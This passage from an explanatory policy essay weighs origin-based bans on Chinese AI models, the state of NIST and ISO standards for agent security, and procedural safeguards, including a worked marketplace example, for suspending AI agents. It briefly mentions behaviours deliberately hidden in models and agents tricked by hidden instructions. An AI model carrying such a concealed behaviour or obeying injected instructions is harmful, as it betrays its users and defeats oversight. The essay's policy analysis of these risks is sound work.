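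The case for such a rule is that tests can't rule out a behaviour that someone has deliberately hidden in a model, and a Chinese developer may have little choice if its government asks it to hide one. The US acted on similar reasoning in 2017, when it ordered federal agencies to remove antivirus software made by the Russian company Kaspersky. Congress then banned the software from government systems. The D.C. Circuit upheld the ban in 2018, accepting that Congress could act on the risk without proving that Kaspersky had done anything wrong.

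The comparison is weaker for open-weight models. Kaspersky's software took regular updates from the company and could send files back to it. An American company can run a downloaded Chinese model on its own computers with no connection to the developer. The model's weights could still contain something harmful, but so could an American model's if an attacker tampered with its training data.

It is also hard to say which models are Chinese. An American company may retrain a Chinese model on its own data and sell it under its own name, so a rule would have to specify how much retraining makes a model no longer Chinese. A contracting agency usually can't see which model a service uses, so it would have to rely on the contractor's word or on attestation.

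If the aim is safer agents, the main objection to excluding them by origin is that the rule doesn't reward safety. A Chinese developer would be excluded however safe its models were, so it would have no reason to improve them. American developers would gain customers whether or not their models were safer, and the two chairs also recommend building up American open models. Other governments could use the same reasoning against American companies. A ban limited to sensitive infrastructure is easier to defend than refusing every agent that runs a Chinese model, especially if the government has to review the ban by a fixed date.

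### What official standards cover

Platforms, certifiers and governments could justify a refusal more easily if they had an accepted test to point to. The US standards agency, NIST, started work on agents in early 2026. In January its Center for AI Standards and Innovation asked companies and researchers how to secure agents against threats such as hidden instructions. In February the centre launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative, and another part of NIST proposed a project on applying existing identity and login standards to agents.

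The proposed project focused on agents that organisations use in their own systems, whereas a shop mostly deals with agents that belong to strangers. The documents from those two months contain questions and plans, but no test that an agent could pass or fail. Companies are also normally free to ignore NIST's guidance.

Companies can be certified for how they manage AI under the main international standard, ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023. An auditor checks the company's procedures, such as how it assesses risks, but does not test whether its assistant can be tricked by a malicious invitation. A companion standard from 2025, ISO/IEC 42006, sets requirements for the auditors. ETSI's baseline does not yet cover the particular risks of agents, and the IETF's draft on signed requests deals only with identity. Official standards are therefore much further along on establishing who sent an agent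 than on establishing whether it is safe. Anyone who refuses an agent as unsafe relies largely on their own judgement, which makes it more important that others can check how they reached it.

### Safeguards, and an assistant suspended by mistake

The WhatsApp dispute suggests several rules that could apply to any decider:

- It publishes its criteria in advance and doesn't keep a "sole discretion" to change them.
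- It applies the same criteria to its own agent.
- It gives reasons that are specific enough for the developer to answer, with the evidence behind them.
- It decides within a fixed time.
- Somebody who did not make the original decision hears the appeal.
- It can suspend an agent immediately in an emergency, but the suspension lapses after a few days unless an independent reviewer confirms it.

CADE's own procedure had several of these features. Meta had five days to appeal, and a tribunal separate from the investigators ruled about six weeks later. Gomes said CADE could review the order if evidence showed that the chatbots did not depend on WhatsApp. CADE also uses interim orders sparingly, having granted them in 26 of the 80 cases where Gomes's staff found that someone had requested one.

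In a hypothetical case, a small developer's assistant places 20,000 orders a week on a large online marketplace that also has its own assistant. The marketplace's published criteria allow it to suspend any assistant if customers dispute more than one in 1,000 of the orders that assistant places. One week, customers dispute 40 of the orders placed by the small developer's assistant, or two in 1,000, because they received two of each item, so the marketplace suspends the assistant.

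The marketplace then has to check its own assistant. Customers have disputed 300 of its 200,000 orders, or 1.5 in 1,000, so it is over the limit too. The marketplace must either suspend its own product or look for a cause that the two assistants share.

The marketplace also has to send the developer a list of the 40 orders. On Tuesday the developer finds the explanation in its records. When the checkout was slow to answer, the assistant sent the order again with the same order number, as the marketplace's instructions required. Since an update on Saturday, the checkout had been treating these repeats as new orders. An independent reviewer confirms this on Wednesday and the assistant returns, having lost about 5,700 orders. If the developer had only been given a general support address and had waited five weeks for an answer, it would have lost 100,000 orders, and many of its customers would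 probably have switched to the marketplace's assistant.

The marketplace could have avoided even the two lost days. Gomes cites a test by Juliette Caminade for interim orders, which also suits emergency suspensions: act if the expected irreparable harm from waiting is greater than the expected irreparable harm from acting by mistake. Let *p* be the chance that the assistant is at fault, *H* the harm it would then do before the review, and *L* the loss from suspending an innocent one. Suspension is justified if:

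*p* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *L*, or equivalently *p* > *L* / (*H* + *L*)

If a review took three days, the assistant would produce about 17 more disputed orders, costing perhaps £20 each, so *H* is £340. If the assistant were suspended for those three days, its developer would lose about 8,570 orders, and if the developer earns £1 on each, *L* is £8,570. To justify suspending it, the marketplace would have to be 96% sure that the assistant was at fault. The marketplace could instead have asked customers to confirm their orders until it found the cause, especially since refunds can repair this kind of harm.

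If customers had reported that the assistant was leaking their card details, *H* might be £500,000. A 2% chance of fault would then be enough to justify suspending it at once. Even so, the suspension should lapse unless confirmed, because *p* changes as people examine the evidence, and a platform with a competing assistant may have little reason to examine it quickly.

A mistake by a certifier or a government would do more damage than one by the marketplace. If a certifier revoked the assistant's certificate, every shop that relied on it would turn the assistant away on the same day. A developer can challenge a government in court, but a small company may run out of money before the judges rule. Quick independent review therefore matters even more for these decisions. Governments will sometimes have secret evidence that they can't send to a developer, but they can show it to a judge with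 security clearance.

The full set of rules would be too much for a small grocer, which has no staff to explain refusals in writing or hear appeals, and whose customers can easily shop elsewhere. The grocer could reasonably just publish its conditions and give developers an address for complaints. If it takes its refusals from a shared list, the list-keeper should have to give reasons and hear appeals.
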